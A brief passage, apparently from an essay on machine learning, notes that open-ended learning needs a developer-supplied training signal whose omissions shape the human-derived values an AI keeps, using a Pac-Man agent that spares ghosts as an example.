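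For now, a developer who wants open-ended learning has to supply a training signal, and its effect on the values the AI copied from people depends on what the signal leaves out. The Pac-Man agent might keep sparing ghosts if its score rewarded that, but then the developer would be giving it a goal again.
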